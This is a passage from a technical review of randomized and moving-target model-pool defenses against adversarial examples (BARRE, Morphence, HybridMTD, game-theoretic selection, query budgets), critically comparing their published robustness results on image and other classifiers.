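Dbouk and Shanbhag calculated how far the robustness of the individual models limits that of the mix. Number the models from hardest to easiest to fool, and write η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M for their errors under attack. Whatever the odds,

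min over k of (η_k / k) ≤ error of the mix ≤ η_M.

The upper bound means that choosing a model at random is never worse than using the worst model in the pool. Ensembles that average their members' outputs have no such guarantee. The mix can reach the lower bound only when the models' weaknesses overlap as little as possible. If ten variants each fail on 70% of images under attack, the error of the mix could be anywhere from 7% to 70%, and the individual errors alone are not enough to narrow that range.

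The lower bound also suggests how weak an added model can be. As a rule of thumb, the error of model m + 1 should be at most 1 + 1/m times that of model m. The second model may have up to twice the error of the first, but the fifth may have only 25% more than the fourth. The limit is strict only for the second model, because a mix of two models can't beat the better one alone if the other is more than twice as easy to fool.

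Finding the best odds is also harder with more models. For three models, Dbouk and Shanbhag reduced the search to ten possibilities: one model always, two equally often, all three equally often, or one model half the time and the others a quarter each. For larger pools, they used a program that attacks the system at its current odds, counts how often each model fails, and shifts the odds away from the models that fail most. Repeating this leads to the best odds if the attack always finds the most damaging input.

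### Training for a random draw

BARRE, the training method in the same 2023 paper, applies these results. It adversarially trains one network, copies its weights to start the next, and trains the copy on adversarial examples made against the whole mix, including the copy itself. It periodically recalculates the odds of picking each network, then adds further networks in the same way. Including the new network in the attack keeps that network from becoming easy to fool, as it did in BAT, where this was the main weakness. Because each network starts from the previous one's weights, BARRE also makes variants from a base model.

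The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack, with input changes of up to 0.031. For comparison, Dbouk and Shanbhag also adversarially trained networks separately and drew from them at random.

| Design | Networks in the mix | One adversarially trained network | Mix of separately trained networks | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
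| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

BARRE raised accuracy under attack by three to five percentage points over a single network, and it raised clean accuracy slightly. But the separately trained networks, which were not trained to differ, achieved 71% to 91% of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from random starting weights and the robustness of the individual members.

The results are also far from the theoretical limit. If five ResNet-20 networks were each as robust as the first and their weaknesses didn't overlap, picking one at random would give a robust accuracy of about 88%. BARRE reached 47%, so on most images where an attacker can fool any of the networks, a single input probably fools most of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge this gap and see it as room for improvement.

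BARRE's clearer advantage is that it takes less computation, because it runs only one network for each answer. MRBoost, a method for training ensembles that average their outputs, reached 46.34% with four ResNet-20 networks, about the same as BARRE's 46.44%, but it has to run all four every time. When Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random from five MobileNetV1 networks trained with MRBoost, the best probabilities gave the fifth network no chance of being picked, so a network can be useful in an average without being useful in a random draw.

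### Can one deterministic classifier do as well?

A defender with several variants could combine them by a fixed rule, such as a vote, instead of drawing one at random. Randomness is therefore needed only if a random draw beats every possible deterministic classifier, not just each member of the pool.

Pinot and colleagues proved that for any deterministic classifier there is a mix of two classifiers with a better worst-case score. To build it, they find the best attack on the original classifier, find the best classifier against that attack, and choose between the two classifiers at random. In their illustration, an attacker can push eight points across a boundary. Moving the boundary, as adversarial training does, stops five of these attacks but allows four new ones, so seven succeed. With the random mix, two of the original attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones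 succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

The theorem covers tasks with two classes and assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize and incurs a penalty, either for each image they alter or for how far they move it. Pinot and colleagues included the penalty to represent limits on queries or the risk of detection. Without it, the attacker loses nothing by moving images even when the attack can't succeed, and in the paper's example the defender then has no reason to change the original classifier.

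Gnecco Heredia and colleagues considered an attacker who faces no penalty and reached the opposite conclusion for two classes: for any randomized classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. A pool of three equally likely variants shows why. If k of the variants choose class 1 for an input, a variant drawn at random chooses class 1 with probability k/3. The probability is the same if we instead draw a threshold of one, two or three votes at random and choose class 1 when k reaches it. Under attack, the pool's error equals the average error of the three threshold rules, and at least one of those deterministic rules must do no worse than the average.

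For a yes-or-no task such as detecting malware, a vote with the right threshold is at least as robust as a random draw from the same pool. That threshold may not be a simple majority, so the defender has to find it, and voting also requires running all the variants. Any single variant may still be less robust than the random draw. In one of the paper's examples, no straight-line classifier has an error below 1/3 under attack, while an equal mix of two of them has an error of 1/4. A deterministic classifier has to combine both lines to match the mix.

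With more than two classes, a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely images, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. An attacker can alter any two neighboring images into the same input, but no other pair. A deterministic classifier has to give each shared input one label, so it can protect only one of any two neighbors and at most two of the five images, for an error of 3/5. A randomized classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability, which protects every image half the time and gives an error of 1/2.

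A smaller example shows again that knowing which pairs of images overlap isn't enough to tell whether randomness helps. Suppose an attacker can alter any two of three images, each from a different class, into the same input. If no input is within reach of all three, the lowest possible error is 2/3 for a deterministic classifier and 1/2 for a randomized one. If one input is within reach of all three, the lowest possible error is 2/3 for both, even though the same pairs overlap.

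Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that randomness can help only if the data contain certain structures, such as a ring of at least four images or a group in which every pair overlaps but the whole group does not. These structures don't guarantee a benefit. In a ring of four equally likely images, a deterministic classifier can protect two opposite images, and randomness can't reduce the resulting error of 1/2. But Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also constructed data for which the advantage of randomness is nearly 50 percentage points.

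These theorems compare the best possible classifiers, not trained networks. In the multiclass case, the advantage of randomness also requires that an attacker can alter images from different classes into the same input. Otherwise, some deterministic classifier makes no errors under attack, and randomness cannot improve on it. A randomized pool could still help in practice, but only because trained networks are far from matching that classifier.

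### What "enough" means

For each image, there is a largest share of the pool's variants that a single permitted input can fool. If each variant is equally likely to answer, the pool is diverse enough when this share, averaged over all images, is no greater than the error the defender will accept. If the defender only wants the pool to have a lower error than its best variant, the average matching penny gap must exceed the difference between the average variant's error and the best variant's. Systemic adversarial robustness, which counts how many inputs an attacker needs to fool a given part of the pool, is related but doesn't directly give the share that one input can fool.

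The average transfer rate doesn't determine the size of group a. In the earlier example, an attacker can fool each of two models on 70% of images, with c1 = c2 = 10 and d = 20. Suppose 10% of the examples made for either model also fool the other. Group a must then contain at least seven of every 100 images, but it could contain as many as 60, because an attack on one model isn't designed to find inputs that fool both. The robust accuracy of the mix is 60 − a/2, so it could range from 30%, which is no better than either model alone, to 56.5%.

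A high transfer rate is more informative than a low one, because every example that transfers fools both the variant it was made for and a second variant. Amich and Eshete measured high rates among CIFAR-10 variants without adversarial training, which suggests that choosing a variant at random from such a pool would add little protection.

But a pool with a higher transfer rate can still be more robust. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two adversarially trained models on only 50% of images, and the same inputs always fool both. The transfer rate is 100% and the robust accuracy is 50%. The pair with 45% robust accuracy has a transfer rate of at most 43%, because each model is vulnerable on 70 images and a single input can fool both on only 30 of them. A defender who chose the pair with the lower transfer rate would get the less robust one.

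Attacking the whole pool at once is a better test, but it can only show that a pool is not diverse enough. If the attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, as the DVERGE networks' drop from 43.36% to 14.88% shows. To be sure that a pool is robust, a defender needs a proof that covers every permitted alteration.

*CEAR* (2026) describes such a proof for ensembles, based on *randomized smoothing*. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the ensemble classify them, and returns the class the ensemble gives most often. It uses these results to calculate a radius within which, with high probability, no alteration of the input changes the answer. If the results aren't clear enough, the ensemble gives no answer. The proof covers all adversarial examples within that radius, including joint ones, but it measures alterations by straight-line distance and applies only to the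 ensemble's combined answer. A pool that sends each query to a single variant would need a different proof.

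## Controlling which model answers and when the pool is replaced

Suppose an altered image fools four of the ten variants in a pool. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the *selection rule*, which determines which variant or combination of variants answers a query. If the system draws one variant at random, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If all ten vote, it fails. Morphence returns the most confident variant's answer, so the attack always succeeds if that variant is one of the four fooled and always fails otherwise.

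The rules also differ in how many variants they run and in whether a repeated input always gets the same answer.

| Selection rule | Variants run for each query | Same answer every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident variant | All | Yes, until the pool changes |
| Detector, then the most confident variant in one group | One group | Yes, until the pool changes |
| Majority vote | All, or fewer with early stopping | Yes, until the pool changes |
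| Uniform random draw | One | No |
| Random subset that votes | The subset | No |
| Random draw with odds from a game | One | No, unless one variant gets all the odds |

Neither fixed nor changing answers are safe by themselves, because an attacker can reuse an input that worked if answers never change and retry one that failed if they do.

### The most confident variant

Morphence runs every variant and returns the prediction of the most confident one. If P_i(c | x) is the probability that variant i gives to class c for input x, the answer is the class with the largest value of

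max over i of P_i(c | x).

Amich and Eshete rejected two simpler rules. They decided against picking a variant at random because that doesn't match the input to a suitable variant, and against a majority vote because adversarially trained variants can be inaccurate on ordinary images. Those variants would decide almost every vote in a CIFAR-10 pool where they make up nine of the ten models.

They also write that repeated attacks seldom succeed, because the random noise in the weights leaves the attacker without a model that always gives the same prediction. This is true only from one pool to the next, because the rule above is not random. Annem (2026), in *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Scheduler for Morphence*, also describes Morphence as switching randomly among its variants, which it does not do within a pool.

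The rule also lets one variant overrule all the others. Suppose nine variants correctly label a photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.90, and the tenth labels it "dog" with a probability of 0.97. Morphence answers "dog". A majority vote would give "cat" by nine to one. Averaging the probabilities would also give "cat", with an average of at least 0.81.

An attacker who has the whole pool therefore only needs to make one variant more confident in a wrong answer than any other variant is in the right one, rather than find a joint adversarial example. The C&W attack has a setting, κ, that controls the target margin between the wrong label and the others. A larger margin requires a larger change to the image. When Song and colleagues altered handwritten digits this way, the changes were almost invisible at κ = 0 and obvious at κ = 45, and at κ = 95 they sometimes erased the digit.

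### Sending suspicious inputs to hardened variants

Morphence's rule works as intended only if the clean-trained variants are more confident on unaltered images and the adversarially trained ones are more confident on altered images. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, checked which variants answered. On CIFAR-10, clean-trained variants answered 91% of the unaltered images, as planned, but also almost all the PGD images and 58% of the FGSM images. PGD can make a clean-trained variant confidently wrong, and the rule then selects that variant.

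Morphence-2.0 adds a detector that checks whether each input is out of distribution (unlike the training data). If the detector flags the input, the most confident adversarially trained variant answers. Otherwise, the most confident clean-trained variant does.

The detector, an existing method called SSD, learns from unlabeled training images to describe each image by a list of features. It groups the training images into clusters and measures how far a new image lies from them using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images vary little.

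Amich and colleagues set the distance threshold at a percentile of the distances measured on clean images. Using the largest of those distances would miss most attacks, because a few clean images score as high as most adversarial ones. At the 95th percentile, for example, 5% of the clean images used for tuning lie above the threshold. A lower percentile catches more attacks but sends more clean images to the less accurate variants.

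The next table compares the accuracy of the two rules, using pools of ten variants and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. Five variants in each MNIST pool and nine in each CIFAR-10 pool were adversarially trained.

| Dataset | Attack | Most confident variant | Detector, 95th percentile | Detector, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.04% | 99.58% | 99.58% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 71.43% | 86.48% | 86.48% |
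| MNIST | PGD | 58.02% | 94.08% | 94.08% |
| MNIST | C&W | 97.75% | 92.28% | 96.41% |
| MNIST | SPSA | 97.77% | 98.07% | 98.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.65% | 83.34% | 79.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 38.78% | 46.82% | 46.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 10.28% | 28.19% | 52.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 40.91% | 45.08% | 44.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SPSA | 62.83% | 70.06% | 75.13% |

The detector helped most against PGD. On CIFAR-10, a 95th-percentile threshold sent only 44% of the PGD images to adversarially trained variants, while a 90th-percentile threshold sent all of them. Using the 90th instead nearly doubled accuracy under PGD but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Only the C&W attack on MNIST did better against the detector than against the original rule, perhaps because C&W looks for the smallest change that works, which makes its images harder to detect.

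On MNIST, the detector sent every clean digit to a clean-trained variant at both thresholds. A threshold at the 90th percentile should flag about a tenth of clean digits if the test digits resemble those used for tuning. Amich and colleagues do not explain why the detector flagged none.

The CIFAR-10 pools have another weakness. Nine of the ten variants are adversarially trained, which leaves one clean-trained variant to answer every query that the detector accepts as ordinary. An attacker whose images stay below the detector's threshold therefore queries the same undefended network until the pool is replaced.

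The tests don't show how hard it is to stay below the threshold. The FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks used the base model's gradients and didn't take the detector into account, but an attacker who knows the detector can include its distance score in the optimization. The tests also allowed changes of up to 0.3, about ten times the 0.031 that Dbouk and Shanbhag allowed on CIFAR-10, and large changes are easier to detect. Song and colleagues had already noted that the C&W attack evades several earlier detectors.

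### Majority votes

A majority vote prevents a single overconfident variant from deciding the answer. When fMTD's variants disagree enough to suggest an attack, the system can prompt the driver, if there is one, to classify the image. Otherwise, it uses the vote.

Song and colleagues based this design on a test with 20 newly trained networks for each of their three datasets. They made adversarial examples on the base model and tested all 20 networks on them. The networks disagreed on 51% of the examples, so checking for complete agreement would have caught about half the attacks. When all 20 agreed, their label was correct 99.5% of the time. The networks that were fooled also tended to give different wrong labels, which made it easier for the right label to get the most votes.

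These results depend on the attacker having only the base model. An attacker who has the whole pool can design an input to make many variants give the same wrong label. If enough of them do, that label wins the vote, and the high agreement makes the input look clean.

A vote also requires running many networks. On the small Jetson computer, running the variants at the same time saved little time, so Song and colleagues ran them one after another and stopped once the answers were clear enough. This was up to five times faster and gave similar accuracy.

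### Random draws and repeated attempts

A uniform draw runs only one variant and gives each an equal chance of answering. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, summarize earlier theory in which this is the best choice against an attacker who starts with a particular malicious input and wants to change it as little as possible. Not randomizing is better if the attacker will accept any input that gets through. The experiments in that earlier work used only two classifiers.

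Random draws are much weaker against an attacker who can retry. If an input fools k of n variants and the system draws afresh each time, the probability of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − k/n)^m.

An input that fools one variant in ten has a 10% chance of succeeding on a single attempt, a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, and about a 90% chance in 22. If the input fools three of the ten, the chance exceeds 90% within seven attempts. If every image can be altered to fool one of the ten variants, a test that allows one attempt per image would measure 90% robust accuracy, but an attacker with 22 attempts per image would succeed on most of them.

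Retries also help an attacker who is still looking for an input the system will accept. Sethi and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including phishing websites and the mouse movements of people and bots. Their defender had 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features. It returned each label with a probability equal to the share of classifiers that chose it, which is the same as answering with one classifier drawn at random. The attacker sent test inputs, noted which the system accepted as legitimate, and made new inputs that resembled those.

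The randomness lowered the attacker's success rate by 22.9% on average, because some inputs were accepted only by luck. The attacker then sent every test input five times and kept only those that passed all five. This recovered 16.7% and left a gap of about 5% compared with the same ensemble without randomness, so most of the protection had come from the attacker trusting single answers.

A defender could calculate the draw from the input and a secret key, so that resubmitting an image always reaches the same variant. But an attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel by the smallest possible step, usually without affecting how many variants the image fools. Limiting queries per user is more useful if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

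### A random subset that votes

In *HybridMTD* (2025), Tahayori, Saad and colleagues combined a random draw with a vote. For each input, their system randomly picks four of ten networks and returns the label with the most votes, breaking ties at random. They argue that four is a good compromise because larger groups would allow fewer combinations and smaller ones would weaken the vote. The first reason holds only for groups of seven or more, since ten networks can form 210 groups of four, 252 of five and 210 of six.

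How much the vote helps depends on how many networks the attacker has fooled. The table gives the success rate of one attempt, assuming the fooled networks all choose the same wrong label and the rest choose the right one.

| Networks fooled out of ten | One drawn at random | Four drawn at random, then a vote | All ten vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% | 0% |
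| 4 | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 93% | 100% |

An input that fools only one network never succeeds against the subset vote. If it fools two, the attacker needs 34 attempts for a 90% chance of success, compared with 11 when a single randomly drawn network answers. But voting helps the attacker once an input fools more than half the pool.

Tahayori and colleagues ran tests on MNIST digits, Twitter sentiment, network connection records (KDD) and heartbeat recordings (MIT-BIH). The ten networks for each dataset varied in design, did not come from a shared base model and were not adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy under C&W and under JSMA, an attack that changes an input's most influential features.

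| Dataset | Attack | One fixed network | One drawn at random | Four drawn at random, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 0.26% | 74.63% | 94.93% |
| MNIST | C&W | 78.92% | 78.15% | 85.03% |
| Twitter | JSMA | 16.59% | 37.39% | 47.71% |
| Twitter | C&W | 31.17% | 33.80% | 35.54% |
| KDD | JSMA | 6.90% | 35.94% | 59.06% |
| KDD | C&W | 11.83% | 79.95% | 97.15% |
| MIT-BIH | JSMA | 59.85% | 67.13% | 84.59% |
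| MIT-BIH | C&W | 52.10% | 50.52% | 68.22% |

Voting beat the single draw in every row, but the attacker aimed each example at only four of the ten networks, even in the white-box tests, where they knew all ten. If an example fools those four and no others, it succeeds at most a third of the time. An attacker who knows all ten would aim at all ten, a case that Tahayori and colleagues leave to future work. On Twitter posts, examples aimed at four networks often fooled most of the others too, and accuracy under FGSM was 22%, compared with 66% on unaltered posts.

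Some of the comparisons with the single draw are also hard to accept. On unaltered data, the two rules have identical published accuracy on all four datasets, which would be a remarkable coincidence. In a test on KDD with examples made on substitute networks, the single draw scored 43.14% and the subset vote 99.84%. The vote can return the right label only if at least one of the four networks gives it. If the networks are right 43% of the time on average, a random four will include a correct one for at most about 94% of inputs. The two figures therefore can't both come from uniform draws from the same pool on the same altered inputs.

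Tahayori and colleagues also compare their 98.69% accuracy under FGSM on MNIST with Morphence's 71.43%, although their attack was weaker. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.1, compared with 0.3 in Morphence's test, and their undefended network already scored 98.16% against it.

### Odds from a game

A defender who knows how each network performs under each likely attack can calculate selection probabilities that work better than choosing each network equally often. The table shows hypothetical accuracies for two networks, A and B, under two attacks.

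| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10% | 60% |
| Attack 2 | 50% | 10% |

A defender who always uses the same network can count on only 10%, because the attacker will choose the attack that works best on it. If A answers with probability q, the expected accuracy is

0.10q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 − 0.50q under attack 1, and

0.50q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.40q under attack 2.

Raising q increases accuracy against attack 2 but reduces it against attack 1. Worst-case accuracy is highest at q = 5/9, where both attacks leave an accuracy of about 32%, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the odds. Equal odds would guarantee 30%.

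MTDeep and EI-MTD choose which model answers by solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after learning it. The Bayesian version is needed because the system can't tell whether a query comes from an honest user or an attacker, so it weights each possibility by its probability.

Including honest users can change the best odds completely. Suppose A classifies 95% of unaltered inputs correctly and B 85%. If 10% of queries are attacks, using A for everything gives an overall accuracy of 86.5%, while the 5/9 mix gives 84.7%. In this example, the mix is worth using only if more than a sixth of the queries are attacks. Below that, the defender's best strategy in the game is to use one fixed network. MTDeep's odds also sometimes assign every query to one network, as the next section describes.

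The guarantee also covers only the attacks in the table. Sengupta and colleagues say that the attacker can't do better by choosing strategically among the known attacks. A third attack that looks for joint adversarial examples might leave both networks at 12% accuracy. Against either network alone, it would be slightly weaker than the best existing attack, but it would cut the mix's guaranteed accuracy from 32% to 12%. Adding the new attack to the game wouldn't raise the guarantee, because accuracy under it is 12% whatever the odds of choosing each network.

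The attacker in this game also has to use the same attack on every image. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attacker chooses the best input for each image separately, so their best odds for two models were always either equal or entirely on one model, never 5/9. A defender who calculates odds from average accuracies may therefore get less protection than the game's solution suggests.

StratDef, a moving target defense for malware detection, also chooses its models strategically. Annem used game theory to choose among models in Morphence-style pools of vision transformers. The variants had different amounts of Gaussian noise and adversarial training against the main white-box attacks. Annem reports that choosing among the best variants this way improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

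### Inconsistent answers for honest users

Random selection also affects people who aren't attacking anything. If someone uploads the same photograph twice, two different variants may answer and give different labels. With n equally likely variants, the probability of this is

((n − 1)/n) · d,

where d is the average disagreement between two variants on ordinary inputs. With ten variants that disagree on 10% of images, 9% of repeated uploads get a different label the second time.

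When a variant is drawn at random for each query, the variety that protects against attacks can make answers less consistent for honest users. Accuracy alone doesn't show this inconsistency. A pool can be right 85% of the time because its variants all fail on the same 15% of images, or because each fails on a different 15%. In the second case, almost any image can sometimes get a wrong answer, which makes errors hard to reproduce and decisions hard to review. A vote among the same variants would correct most of these errors.

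Deterministic selection rules give the same input the same answer while a pool lasts, but replacing the pool can change that answer. Morphence may label a photograph correctly one day and mislabel the same photograph the next. How often this happens depends on how often the defender replaces the pool.

### How Morphence sets the query budget

Amich and Eshete replace the pool because an attacker can eventually map any finite set of variants. Someone who guesses the size of the pool and watches its predictions could work out which variant answers which inputs. Amich and Eshete considered refusing to answer suspicious users instead, but thought this would turn away too many honest ones.

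A replacement has to be ready when the old pool expires. Write T_n for the time needed to build a pool of n variants, K_t for the number of pools in reserve at time t, and T_q for the time needed to answer one query. If each pool answers Q_max queries, the reserve lasts for K_t · Q_max · T_q. This must be longer than the time needed to build another pool:

K_t · Q_max · T_q > T_n.

A smaller budget gives an attacker less time with each pool, so Amich and Eshete choose the smallest value that the condition allows:

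Q_max = ⌈T_n / (K_t · T_q)⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If building a pool takes 3,600 seconds, five pools are in reserve and a query takes 0.05 seconds, the budget is 3,600 / (5 × 0.05) = 14,400 queries. Strictly, the condition requires 14,401, because at 14,400 the reserve runs out just as the new pool is ready.

This budget is not sustainable at full load, when 14,400 queries take 12 minutes and the system uses five pools an hour but builds only one. Once only one pool is left in reserve, the formula gives a budget of 72,000 queries, or one replacement an hour. Starting with a larger reserve delays this but can't prevent it. To keep replacing pools every 12 minutes, the defender would have to build five at a time.

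The formula also assumes that queries arrive back to back. If only one arrives per second, the system can replace the pool every 3,600 queries and still keep up. If it answers several queries at once, it uses up the reserve faster than the formula predicts. T_q also depends on the selection rule. Morphence runs all its variants for each answer, which takes longer than drawing one variant and running only that.

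In their published tests, Amich and Eshete did not use the formula but gave each pool a fixed budget of 1,000 queries.

Some attacks need far fewer queries than the budget of 14,400. The attack on Google's Cloud Vision service in *Guessing Smart* used 346, so an attacker who sent all the queries could complete about 41 attacks of that size before the pool expired. But queries from all users count toward the budget. On a busy service where the attacker sends only 1% of the queries, they would get 144 per pool and have to continue the same attack across several pools.

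### Queries, clocks and idle time

Replacing a pool when it reaches its query budget limits how much anyone can learn by probing it, but also gives outsiders some control over when replacements happen. An attacker can send thousands of meaningless queries to force replacements until the reserve is empty. On a service that gets few queries, a pool might stay in use for weeks, long enough for an attacker who has stolen its weights to study them. Outsiders may also be able to discover the budget, a problem covered in the next section.

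Replacing the pool at fixed times avoids both problems, because traffic doesn't affect the schedule. But it doesn't limit the number of queries between replacements, so an attacker with many accounts can send as many as the service will answer. A defender could replace the pool after a set time or a set number of queries, whichever comes first, as long as new pools are ready in time.

For fMTD, Song and colleagues suggest making new variants after each software release from the car's manufacturer, and then either periodically or whenever the computer is idle. A new variant can replace the oldest one, so the pool changes gradually. This method needs no reserve of complete pools, but it sets no firm limit on a variant's age, because a computer that is always busy never makes new variants.

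Gradual replacement also takes longer to stop an attack that already works. If an altered road sign fools 15 of 20 variants into giving the same wrong label, at least five of those 15 must be replaced before that label can lose its majority, and more if the new variants are also fooled. Amich and Eshete consider it safer to replace the whole pool at once, without waiting for idle time.

### Whether old adversarial examples still work

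Replacing the pool helps only if inputs that fooled the old pool fail on the new one. To test this, Amich and Eshete ran the SPSA query attack against one Morphence pool and sent the resulting images to the next four pools. On average, about 87% of the MNIST examples that had fooled the first pool failed on a later one, compared with only about 21% on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST figure is probably based on few examples, because Morphence as a whole misclassified only about 2% of digits under SPSA. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified nearly 40% of images under the same attack, including some that it would have misclassified anyway. Amich and colleagues report the same two percentages for Morphence-2.0, even though it selects variants differently, so they may have reused the earlier measurements.

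An attacker can also prepare several examples for the same purpose. If each has a 79% chance of surviving a replacement, the CIFAR-10 rate, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of three survives is 99%. At the MNIST rate of 13%, it is 34%. The outcomes are unlikely to be fully independent, since examples made against the same pool may exploit the same weakness, but even a single CIFAR-10 example is more likely than not to survive.

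Replacing the pool more often wouldn't solve this problem. Morphence makes every pool from the same base model, so the fifth pool is as closely related to the first as the second is. An adversarial example that relies on a weakness of the base model can keep working through any number of replacements. An attacker who knows the method can also look for such examples in advance, without reproducing the exact pool in use, by adding noise to a copy of the base model, retraining many variants and searching for inputs that fool most of them.

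## What tests of model pools have shown

The 2021 tests of Morphence used five attacks, each allowed to change a pixel value by up to 0.3. For FGSM and C&W, the attacker had the base model's weights. For SPSA, the attacker queried the target. In the other two attacks, the attacker used Copycat to train a copy of the target, then ran FGSM or C&W on the copy.

The table gives accuracy on 5,000 altered test images per dataset. In cells with two figures, the first is for CIFAR-10 pools in which eight of the ten variants were adversarially trained, and the second is for pools in which nine were.

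| Dataset | Attack | Base model | One adversarially trained network | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 9.98% | 42.38% | 71.43% |
| MNIST | C&W | 0% | 0% | 97.75% |
| MNIST | SPSA | 29.04% | 59.43% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | FGSM on a copy | 40.33% | 72.75% | 74.06% |
| MNIST | C&W on a copy | 97.04% | 98.63% | 98.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 19.98% | 36.62% | 36.44% / 38.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 1.25% | 1.34% | 44.50% / 40.91% |
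| CIFAR-10 | SPSA | 38.96% | 59.08% | 60.85% / 62.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM on a copy | 16.95% | 39.26% | 39.75% / 40.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W on a copy | 51.36% | 54.72% | 58.12% / 55.03% |

Amich and Eshete write that Morphence outperformed adversarial training in all cases, though with eight hardened variants it was very slightly behind under FGSM on CIFAR-10. They report an average advantage on MNIST of about 55 percentage points across FGSM, C&W and SPSA. C&W accounts for more than half of that, and without it the average is about 34 points. On CIFAR-10, Morphence has a large advantage only against C&W examples made on the base model.

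### Attacks made on a different model

In Amich and Eshete's FGSM and C&W attacks, the attacker had white-box access only to the base model, which Morphence never uses to answer queries. Both are therefore transfer attacks against Morphence, although Amich and Eshete call them white-box. The adversarially trained network seems to have faced a harder test. It classified 0% of the C&W digits correctly in one row of the results table and 98.63% in the row where the examples came from a copy, so the 0% almost certainly comes from an attack on its own weights.

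The rows with copies are a fairer comparison because the attacker used a copy of each system. In those rows, Morphence's lead over adversarial training on MNIST shrinks to 1.3 points under FGSM and 0.2 under C&W. On CIFAR-10, the lead is 0.3 to 3.4 points. With 5,000 test images, chance alone can produce a gap of a point or more.

The FGSM results on MNIST fit this explanation. The adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 42.38% to 72.75% when the attacker had to use a copy. Morphence's rose only from 71.43% to 74.06%, because its attacker worked on a different model both times.

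C&W examples also transfer badly in general. The base model has no defense, yet it classified 97.04% of digits correctly when the C&W examples came from a copy, only slightly below Morphence's 97.75%.

C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the base model. Suppose the attack stops when the wrong class has a score of 5.01 and the right class 5.00. A variant whose scores differ from the base model's by a few hundredths may still give the right answer, even though a slightly larger change would fool it too. A higher value of κ, the attack's confidence setting, would push the image farther past the boundary. The appendix of Amich and Eshete lists settings for FGSM, PGD and SPSA but none for C&W, so a reader can't tell whether the attack stopped at the boundary.

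Pools of four variants, without any adversarial training, kept about 91% accuracy under C&W on MNIST and about 42% on CIFAR-10. Hardening more variants did not help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was lower with nine hardened variants out of ten than with eight. So the C&W figures mostly show that the variants' boundaries are not exactly where the base model's are.

Under FGSM, which always takes a step of the full permitted size, a pool of four models without adversarial training classified only about 18% of the digits correctly, compared with 9.98% for the base model. Most of Morphence's accuracy under FGSM therefore depends on the adversarially trained models, and the noise and retraining contribute little.

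### The query attack

SPSA is the only attack in the table that worked directly on Morphence's outputs, so its results are more relevant. Against SPSA, Morphence beat the adversarially trained network by 38 points on MNIST and by two to four on CIFAR-10. Amich and Eshete attribute this to the moving target, which they say disrupts the attack as it tries successive changes.

The numbers in the paper make this unlikely. The attack used 128 samples in each of 10 rounds, or 1,280 queries per image if each sample is one query. Each pool had a budget of 1,000 queries. If the attacker's queries had counted toward that budget, every pool would have expired before the attack on its first image finished. But the evaluation assigned 1,000 test images to each pool and counted only those. The pool apparently stayed the same throughout each attack, and Morphence's selection rule is deterministic within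 a pool, so the defense would not have changed during an attack.

The attack was also weak. It left the undefended base model with 29% accuracy on MNIST and 39% on CIFAR-10, although changes of 0.3 are large and C&W had reduced the same networks to 0% and 1.25%. An attack that fails so often on an undefended network gives little information about a defended one. FGSM had a similar problem on CIFAR-10. Examples made with the base model's own gradients fooled it slightly less often than examples made on a copy, but a good white-box attack should work at least as well as one made on a copy.

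When Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete later added PGD to the tests, the original Morphence rule scored 58% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. The PGD examples also came from the base model, so the attacker had less access to Morphence than in the SPSA attack but did far more damage by using a better method.

The CIFAR-10 figures can be compared with more recent ones only with care. Most later work limits changes to about 0.031, roughly a tenth of Morphence's limit. Li and colleagues reported 51.8% for their ensemble in 2025, under a much smaller limit but against a much stronger set of attacks, run on the ensemble itself.

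### A pool that protects a power grid

In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) applied Morphence's method outside image classification. Grid operators estimate the grid's state from meter readings and reject readings that are physically inconsistent. An attacker who knows the grid well enough can forge readings that pass this check. Operators can add a neural network trained to recognize such forgeries, but the attacker may then be able to adjust the forgery to pass both tests.

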